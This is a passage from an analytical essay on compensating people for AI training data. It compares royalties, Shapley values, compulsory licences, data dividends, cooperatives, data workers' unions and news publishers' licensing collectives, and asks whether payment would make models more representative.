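Another buyer has 100 users, of whom 80 hold view X and 20 hold view Y, and values each user served at 1. View X is therefore worth 80 and view Y 20. Under the same six orders, Ana gets 40, Ben 40 and Chloe 20. Chloe's work and view are the same for both buyers, but she earns twice as much as Ana from the buyer who wants coverage and half as much as Ana from the buyer who wants to serve its users.

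Payment therefore depends on the buyer's aim. Chloe may believe, perhaps rightly, that models ought to represent her community, but that doesn't affect what the formula pays her unless the buyer agrees. For royalties to reward people for making the model more representative, the developer would have to define value as closeness to a target population.

Paying people their marginal value, as Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues hoped to do, gives a different result. Without Ana, the model would still have view X from Ben, so the coverage buyer loses nothing if she is removed. The same is true of Ben. Each would get 0 and Chloe would get 1, leaving half of the total value of 2 undistributed. People who hold common views would earn almost nothing, although the model would lose those views if all of them were removed.

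The Shapley value avoids that problem but rewards people for submitting duplicates. If Ana opens a second account and submits her view again, each of the three accounts holding view X gets a third of the 80. Ana collects 53 instead of 40, and Ben's share falls to 27. Copying data is free, so a developer would need to detect duplicates and paraphrases before paying anyone.

Calculating exact Shapley values is also impractical, because the developer has to know how good the model would be with every possible group of contributors. Three people form eight possible groups and 20 form more than a million, so researchers use approximations. Wührl and colleagues mention one proposal to pay creators based on Shapley values, but describe attribution for language models as "still largely unsolved". Outsiders couldn't check the payments anyway, since commercial developers don't disclose their training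 data.

Some contributors could be paid nothing, depending on how the value of their data is measured. Fan and colleagues' model scored slightly higher on general knowledge tests when trained without text from sites that had refused AI crawlers, so those publishers' marginal value on the tests was negative. A Shapley calculation would probably give them a higher value, because it also counts the orders in which their text is added early, before other sites have supplied similar text.

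### Compulsory licences and the state of India's proposal

Governments could avoid measuring contributions by fixing the payment in law. Under a compulsory licence, developers may train on published works without asking, but must pay a set fee. A central body collects the money and divides it among copyright holders. Wührl and colleagues note that such blanket licences may meet creators' financial interests without anyone having to trace each answer to its sources.

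An Indian government committee proposed a version of this in December 2025. In *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, Thyagarajan summarizes the plan as a mandatory blanket licence for any copyrighted work that a developer has lawfully accessed, with royalties fixed by statute. The committee did not decide whether existing Indian law allowed training without payment.

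On July 24, 2026, the Delhi High Court refused a request by the news agency ANI to stop OpenAI from using ANI's articles while their lawsuit continued. Justice Amit Bansal provisionally held that, on the facts so far, the training fell within an exception to copyright. He added that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from multiple sources.

That reasoning is a better argument against separate negotiations than against the committee's plan, which would give developers one licence for everything. The ruling interprets current law, which Parliament could still change. But the plan has stalled. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported on October 4 that the committee had not yet prepared the second working paper it had promised by February.

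How a central fund divides its money matters as much as how it collects it. If it splits $100 million equally among a million registered works, each work earns $100. A publisher with 10,000 titles gets $1 million, and a schoolteacher who never registered her blog gets nothing for it. Dividing the money by readership would favor famous authors even more. A compulsory licence also takes away an author's right to refuse, which some authors value more than the fee.

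### An equal dividend

Under an equal dividend, everyone receives the same payment, whether or not they have written anything. Alaska already pays one from part of its oil wealth, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for a "data dividend" in 2019 without settling on a formula. A dividend needs no record of who contributed what. This helps with the problem Acemoglu and colleagues describe, because if the teacher's neighbors have already revealed much of what she thinks, no one can cleanly separate her contribution from theirs.

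The payment per person could be trivial or substantial. The $60 million a year that Google pays for Reddit's posts would come to 60 cents each if divided among 100 million people. Jones and Tonetti guess that data of every kind accounts for at most 5 percent of national output. In a $30 trillion economy, 5 percent would be more than $5,000 for each American adult. Even if data did account for that much, a tax could collect only part of the money.

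Supporters of data as labour mostly dislike this approach. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues associate universal basic income with the view of data as capital, because it compensates people for being replaced and doesn't recognize them as producers. They want people to take pride in data work. According to Wührl and colleagues, OpenAI has argued that AI will eventually bring "universal prosperity" supported by some kind of basic income. That would presumably end writers' worries about money, but the prospect may not reassure writers who have rent to pay now.

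### Would payment make models more representative?

People who support paying for data often hope that payment will also make models reflect more people's values. This can happen only if payment brings in a wider range of contributors, their contributions change the training data, and the new data changes the model.

Payment can widen contribution only if people have to contribute something new to get it. An equal dividend fails because people receive it whether or not they contribute. Royalties and compulsory licences pay for works that already exist, so at first they don't change who contributes, although they may encourage new writing later. A compulsory licence could bring in text from sites that now refuse crawlers, but because the sites would lose the right to refuse, not because they would be paid. Wages and direct purchases are more likely to widen contribution.

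The evidence is mixed on whether pay brings in more or different people. Lottery tickets brought in less motivated blood donors in Switzerland, and paid rating work attracts people who would never volunteer for an open-source project. But Zhang and colleagues paid well and still ended up with too few women in India and too few less-educated Americans. The low elasticities that suggest buyer power also suggest that higher pay brings in little extra work. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 10 percent raise produces only 5 percent more work. These elasticities come from people already using Mechanical Turk or Bing's rewards, though, so they don't show how many newcomers a first payment would attract.

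Payment can also replace one skew with another. Suppose half of a population is rich and half is poor. Without payment, 6 percent of the rich and 2 percent of the poor donate their chats, so 25 percent of donors are poor. When a developer offers $20, 20 percent of the rich and 40 percent of the poor accept, so 67 percent of sellers are poor. The paid group is larger and somewhat closer to the population's even split, but it overrepresents the poor instead of the rich.

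The developer can correct for this with quotas, which are much easier to fill when people are paid. Drawing a sample and then paying reluctant members as much as it takes to get their answers is much better than offering everyone $20.

The effect of wider contribution on the training data depends on what the developer does with the new text. Suppose payments raise a group's share of collected text from 1 to 3 percent, but a quality filter keeps 3 percent of the group's documents and 9 percent of everyone else's. The group then makes up about 1 percent of the final data, up from about 0.3 percent before the payments. Changing the filter to keep both kinds of text at the same rate would also have raised the group's share to 1 percent, without any payments.

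The last premise is best supported when the money pays for example answers, which usually change a model's positions more than ratings of similar answers do.

The hope is reasonable for one kind of payment, in which a developer pays a properly drawn sample of people to write or judge answers and keeps what they produce. Most of the improvement would come from the sampling. None of the five proposals requires such sampling, and a developer can do it without changing who owns data.

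A developer could afford a direct test. It could take a random sample from a known population, offer each person nothing, $10 or $50 for the same set of answers, and record who accepts. It could then train copies of one model, each on the same amount of data from the people who accepted one of the offers, and measure how far each copy's answers are from those of the whole population. If the copies didn't differ, payment would have to be justified in other ways.

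### Paying for fairness or to keep people writing

Many supporters of payment wouldn't be troubled by that result. Posner, in *On cultural monopsonies and data-as-labor*, describes the present arrangement as a "massive transfer of wealth from ordinary people to the tech titans". On this view, contributors should share in the profits because they helped to produce them, regardless of the model's values, just as a farmworker deserves wages whether or not the meals reflect his tastes.

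The usual reply is that companies already pay people with free services. This is fair for someone who uses a free chatbot that trains on her conversations, though Posner answers that such payment is the same for everyone, so it gives nobody a reason to provide better data. The free-services argument is much weaker for the teacher whose blog post was copied, because the company gave her nothing in exchange and she may never have used its products.

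Fairness doesn't settle which scheme to choose. People who think reward should follow contribution will prefer royalties, while those who think a model draws on a whole society's language and knowledge will prefer a dividend. Chloe's payments depend entirely on who is buying, which shows how unstable the idea of contribution is.

Others defend payment as a way to keep people writing. Wührl and colleagues argue that creators without meaningful incentives will contribute less new work, which would eventually hurt developers too. This argument supports paying for new writing but not an equal dividend, and it applies less to people who write for reputation or to advance a cause.

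That unevenness is a more convincing reason to think payment affects values than the hope that it will draw in new voices. Professional reporters and novelists need an income, so they will probably be among the first to stop if writing no longer pays. Companies promoting products and campaigners promoting causes will keep publishing for free, because they want models to learn from them. Similarly, reputable news sites are already far more likely than misinformation sites to refuse crawlers. Payment might be worth having even if it does little to widen the range of contributors, because it stops that range from narrowing.

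Whatever the reason for paying, an individual is in a weak position to demand payment. In the example from Acemoglu and colleagues, User 2 accepts 0.57 for data she values at 3 only because User 1 is selling too. Both would be better off if neither sold. But the platform could then get User 1 to sell by offering slightly more than 0.5, so an agreement to refuse would protect User 2 only if it bound them both.

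## Bargaining through cooperatives, unions and collective licences

An agreement that binds every seller needs an organization to negotiate and enforce it. A developer loses nothing when one schoolteacher stops posting about immigration. If she and 100,000 other teachers gave one organization control over their writing, the organization could withhold all of it until a developer accepted its terms. It could restrict how the developer used the text, hire an auditor to check, and divide the income among its members.

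Several kinds of organization could do this, and the teacher would have more say in some than in others.

| Body | Members | Who decides | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cooperative | People who supply data | The members, usually with one vote each | The data they pool |
| Data trust | None, since it serves beneficiaries | Trustees, who owe the beneficiaries a legal duty | Data that people place in it |
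| Data workers' union | Raters and labellers | Officers whom the members elect | Whether members work, and on what terms |
| Collective licensing body | Copyright holders, often publishers | Usually a board | Licences to the members' works |

A union has little control over ratings its members have already delivered, because the client normally owns them. A licensing body that deals only with publishers might not admit the teacher.

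### The case for bargaining together

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) argues that because technology companies depend on data from the public, people can put pressure on a company without any contract by changing the data they supply. They can withhold or delete their data, which the paper calls a data strike. They can also poison a system with misleading data or give good data to a competitor. Whether the company gives in depends on how much its product suffers or its competitor gains.

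Four years later, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, added an economic argument:

1. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, however much it cost to produce.
2. Copyright, secrecy and the sheer difficulty of extracting insights from large amounts of text have let producers keep some of the value.
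3. AI makes that extraction easy, even from works whose exact wording copyright protects.
4. Producers will therefore publish less or keep more secret, and the companies with the most capital will gain most from whatever remains public.
5. Bodies that represent many producers can restore a price by controlling access, and can also negotiate over how developers use the data and what they must report.

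The first premise is strongest for old text that anyone can copy, and weaker for current news, which developers pay for. The fourth premise is a forecast. In its extreme version, which the paper calls a "capital singularity", a few owners or even one end up with the wealth and information.

The paper doubts that regulation can solve the problem, partly because AI companies have so much political influence. But its own plan depends on governments clarifying or relaxing competition law, which the same companies could lobby against. The fifth premise also requires that developers can't replace what members withhold, members stay united, and the law lets them bargain jointly.

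### Whether developers can replace withheld data

Small strikes achieve little because large developers have more data than they need. If errors fall with the amount of data raised to the power −0.08, the rate Jones and Tonetti took from image recognition, the remaining data produces this many errors relative to the original:

- **A strike that removes 10 percent: 0.9^(−0.08) ≈ 1.008**
- **A strike that removes 50 percent: 0.5^(−0.08) ≈ 1.057**

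Even losing half the data would raise errors by only about 6 percent. Because of these diminishing returns, helping a competitor is more effective than withholding data. *Data Leverage* cites earlier work in which about 20 percent of a system's users could give a rival around 80 percent of the best possible performance. A rival to a leading chatbot would still need the computing power to use the data.

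Developers can also find substitutes for particular publishers. After honoring existing opt-outs, Fan and colleagues also removed the remaining articles from 1,158 news publishers, about 4 percent of the text. The model's average score on general knowledge tests went from 42.8 to 42.6. It did no worse on questions about political claims and changing facts, probably because other sites had republished the news.

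Medical publishers seem harder to replace. When the researchers restored withheld medical text late in training, scores rose from 61.4 to 63.0 on a test of biomedical research and from 44.5 to 46.9 on health and science claims. The models tested were small, and larger ones may depend on such text more or less.

De la Rosa and colleagues report that Norwegian publishers' books and newspapers improved a model trained from scratch by an average of 6.73 percent. When the researchers started from Mistral, an existing model trained mostly on English, the text made very little difference. After seeing the results, some rights holders objected to the release of models trained on newspaper text that the researchers had thought they could share. The researchers removed about a billion words and trained replacements, which performed about as well. Although their text was replaceable, the rights holders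 were able to stop the release of the original models because the researchers respected their agreements.

A developer can also get more training text by having a model rewrite the text it already has. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared more than 1,000 models. With large amounts of data, a mix of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same quality of prediction five to ten times faster than web text alone, while rewritten text alone was no faster. According to *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026), rewrites are now a standard part of pretraining, and the best share of them grows with scale.

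Rewriting weakens a strike when the developer already holds the strikers' old text, because the developer can turn that text into more training data. The rewrites can't include events that happened after the strike began, and faithful rewrites won't add opinions that the originals lacked. The method in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) rewards the rewriting model for staying close to its source.

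These experiments measured capability, so they don't show whether substitutes preserve a group's values. A strike could easily weaken those values in the model. If a group writes 5 percent of the text on a subject and a strike removes half of it, the group's share falls to about 2.6 percent. A group that wants money can accept that risk, but one that wants models to reflect its views would be withholding text that models could learn those views from.

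### Whether members can hold together

Collectives should be strongest where they control nearly all the supply, as they could in a small language. For example, a developer might be willing to pay $1 million for one reliable account of national events that ten newspapers all cover. If all ten refuse to sell separately, they can ask for almost the whole million. If one stays outside the group, the developer can buy from that paper for much less, and the other nine earn nothing. The only paper covering a town's council has more bargaining power over that news, even without allies.

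Strikes by ordinary users are harder to organize. *Data Leverage* cites a survey in which half of respondents were interested in protesting against a technology company by changing how they used its products, and 30 percent already did so. But interest doesn't reliably predict what people will do when protesting makes their own service worse, and according to the paper, strikers usually suffer the effects most.

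Members must also follow the plan accurately. *Sync or Sink* (Karan and Vincent, 2025) found that poor coordination could cut a group's success in influencing an algorithm from 100 percent to just under 60 percent. In one case, a group twice as large but with four times as much error did worse than the smaller one.

Some tactics need only a minority of users to take part. In an experiment described in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), researchers inserted one song into randomly chosen playlists in a music recommender's training data. The system then recommended the song more often, with little effect on other users' recommendations. The researchers made the changes themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that thousands of listeners would cooperate. The tactic can also serve bad causes, and *Data Leverage* acknowledges that hate groups already exploit search engines in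 a similar way. If a developer detects and deletes the planted data, the campaign has the same effect as a data strike.

### What competition law allows

Vincent, Prewitt and Li call the legal obstacles perhaps the most fundamental. In the United States, rivals who agree on a price usually break antitrust law, even if they are small and the buyer is large. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against defense lawyers in Washington, DC, who worked as independent contractors and had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. Employees may strike because unions have an antitrust exemption, but it generally doesn't cover freelancers, which many raters are.

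Music licensing is a more promising precedent. The societies ASCAP and BMI each sell broadcasters a single licence covering all their members' songs. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that such a licence isn't automatically illegal, partly because songwriters could still sell their rights separately.

That freedom makes a collective legally safer but weakens it in negotiations, because a developer can approach its most valuable members one at a time. Vincent, Prewitt and Li want American regulators to announce that joint bargaining over data is lawful, though they concede that a cartel of workers could also harm markets. Some other governments already allow more joint bargaining. European Commission guidelines from 2022 let many self-employed people who work alone bargain together over their working conditions, and Australia has let small businesses negotiate jointly since 2021.

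### Communities that control speech data

Te Hiku Media is a broadcaster owned by a group of iwi, or Māori tribes, in the far north of New Zealand. *MIT Technology Review* reported that in 2018 about 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours of Māori speech for it in ten days. Te Hiku acts as guardian of the recordings, and its licence requires any use of them to benefit Māori. The contributors don't vote on each use, so the arrangement is closer to a trust than to a cooperative.

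Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition system. In 2024 the chipmaker Nvidia reported that the system transcribed Māori with 92 percent accuracy. The community's data clearly changed what software can do, though transcription accuracy doesn't measure a model's values. Withholding recordings has limits, because companies can find Māori speech elsewhere. Te Hiku's staff pointed out in 2023 that OpenAI had trained its speech model, Whisper, on 1,381 hours of Māori from the web, more than four times what the volunteers had recorded.

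Karya, an Indian nonprofit, pays people in rural areas to record and label data in Indian languages. According to *Time* in 2023, it paid at least $5 an hour, many times the local minimum wage, and passed on the proceeds whenever it resold the data. By then it had paid about $800,000 to 30,000 people, an average of about $27 each, so most had earned a useful supplement rather than a living. Workers gain income and a claim on future sales, but they have no vote when Karya chooses projects and negotiates with clients.

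Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, opened its Data Collective in 2025. The collective hosts hundreds of datasets, including Common Voice, a large collection of speech recorded by volunteers. Whoever uploads a dataset sets its terms, but Mozilla doesn't organize uploaders to refuse sales jointly. There appear to be no published figures on what contributors have earned and no evidence that uploaders' terms have changed a model's behavior.

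### Unions of data workers

Data workers have mainly organized over pay and conditions. In May 2023, more than 150 people in Nairobi who had moderated content or labelled data for companies including Facebook, TikTok and OpenAI voted to form a union. In the United States, workers who rated Google's search results for the contractor RaterLabs won a raise in January 2023 after campaigning with the Alphabet Workers Union. Their pay rose from as little as $10 an hour to at least $14.

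The raise didn't give the raters a say over Google's rating guidelines. Better working conditions could improve the data, but no published comparison appears to show that a union contract changed a model's answers.

Raters are also easy to replace. *Wired* reported in September 2025 that more than 200 contractors who evaluated Google's AI products had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions. A strike by general raters would give a developer another reason to use AI graders. Doctors and lawyers who write rubrics are scarcer, so they probably have more bargaining power.

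### News publishers in 2026

Publishers have gone furthest towards collective bargaining. The Reuters Institute describes three organizations that do quite different things.

| Body | Members | What it does | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR) | Over 80, in more than 20 countries | Writes technical and licensing standards; members sign their own deals | A standard for recording how AI products use articles |
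| RSL Collective, now the Internet Licensing Collective | About 1,500 media organizations earlier in 2026 | Sells one licence to its members' content | A first customer, Yahoo |
| Danish Press Publications Collective Management Organisation (DPCMO) | Almost the whole Danish news industry | Negotiates for all its members together | Interim deals with search engines; lawsuits against OpenAI and LinkedIn |

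The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026) reports that members pay all the costs of the coalition, SPUR. Through a new verification standard, SPUR asks AI companies to track when they retrieve news, cite it or use it as evidence, according to Granger's *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard* (2026). Such a log would help publishers bill for live use, but wouldn't show which articles a developer had used in training.

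Members of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, can undercut one another. *The New York Times* joined while keeping its licence with Amazon and continuing its lawsuit against OpenAI (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*).

The Internet Licensing Collective has a more direct way to earn money. Yahoo pays a single fee, linked to revenue, to use members' content in its AI search engine, Scout (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). The amount is secret. Payouts depend on how much content Scout uses and whether it credits the publisher (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*).

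Guaglione also cites an estimate by Mather Economics, an analytics firm for publishers, that collective licensing could bring publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue. The estimate is a projection from an economic model, and a single undisclosed fee from Yahoo does little to support it.

Denmark is the best test of whether publishers can get deals by bargaining together. The DPCMO covers almost every outlet, including the public broadcaster, in a language with few other sources of professional news. No Danish news organization has signed separately with OpenAI. Even so, the DPCMO had no deal with most of the large AI companies when the Reuters Institute wrote about it. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, said that OpenAI and Google, the developer of Gemini, didn't dispute having trained on Danish journalism but refused to pay. The developers already had the old articles, so withholding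 new ones gave the DPCMO limited leverage, and it turned to the courts.

None of the three bodies appears to have reported a change in how a model answers contested questions. Their deals may seldom affect training anyway. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Rob Kelly, who has tallied 99 public deals, finds that training is becoming less common in them. Yahoo's licence, for instance, is for AI search.

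### Whose values a collective carries

People who join a collective may differ from those who don't, and its leaders may differ from both. Suppose that 50 percent of all teachers want more immigration, compared with 70 percent of those who join a teachers' data cooperative and 80 percent of its board. A developer that treats the board's views as those of all teachers would overestimate support by 30 percentage points. Surveying the members would reduce the error to 20 points, but only a sample of all teachers would remove it.

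SPUR's members range from *The New York Times* to Blog Preston, an independent local site in England (Granger, 2026, *AI doesn't adhere to borders*). Its board is less varied. *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers* (Owen, 2026) lists the *Daily Mail*'s owner, the *Financial Times*, the BBC, Sky News, the Associated Press and three large newspaper groups as board members. These organizations differ politically but share the interests of large publishers.

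A licensing body's voting rules can decide which members' interests win. Suppose one large publisher brings in 60 percent of the body's income and nine small publishers bring in the rest. The large publisher wants a higher fee, while the small ones would accept a lower one if the AI developer promised to use more local news. The small publishers win 9 to 1 if each member has one vote, but lose 60 to 40 if votes are weighted by income.

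Reporters and novelists may not belong to the group that bargains over their work, because their publishers hold the rights. Wührl and colleagues point out that creators and publishers often want different things. For example, publishers largely oppose the Internet Archive's free digital library, while many authors support it. A publishers' coalition negotiating on behalf of journalism may therefore agree to terms that journalists would reject.

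Even a perfectly democratic body may control only the first step in training. If the teachers license a million posts, the developer can still filter most of them out, tell its raters to prefer neutral answers, and combine the ratings by majority vote. The teachers would have no influence over those decisions.

### Buying money or a say in the rules

Suppose a developer offers 100,000 teachers $2 million for their posts, or $20 each. The cooperative could instead take less money and ask for terms that affect the model:

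- The developer reports what share of the posts survived its filters.
- A random sample of teachers writes example answers to questions about education, and the developer trains on them.
- The cooperative can comment on rating instructions for those questions before the developer uses them.
- An independent tester measures how far the model's answers are from those of teachers in general, using questions the developer hasn't seen.

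The second term would probably change the model most, and the fourth would show whether the second had worked. Teachers can easily check that $20 has arrived, but a promise to "consider" their views is almost impossible to enforce. A better contract would set a target, such as reducing the distance from 0.30 to 0.20, and make the developer pay if it missed the target.

Anyone outside the cooperative could fairly object to such a contract. Paying the teachers leaves the model unchanged for other users, but giving them control over its answers also affects parents and pupils, whom nobody asked. Bargaining power comes from having scarce data, which is a poor reason to give one group more say over a model that everyone uses. By contrast, Anthropic added a principle on disability rights to Claude's constitution based on the views of a broad sample of Americans, who had no data to withhold.

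A collective has a stronger claim to set the rules for a model that serves its own members. Te Hiku did this for speech, and a cooperative could do something similar by fine-tuning an open model. If a thousand teachers each answered 13 prompts, they would cover as many as InstructGPT's contractors did, and they could also vote on the instructions.
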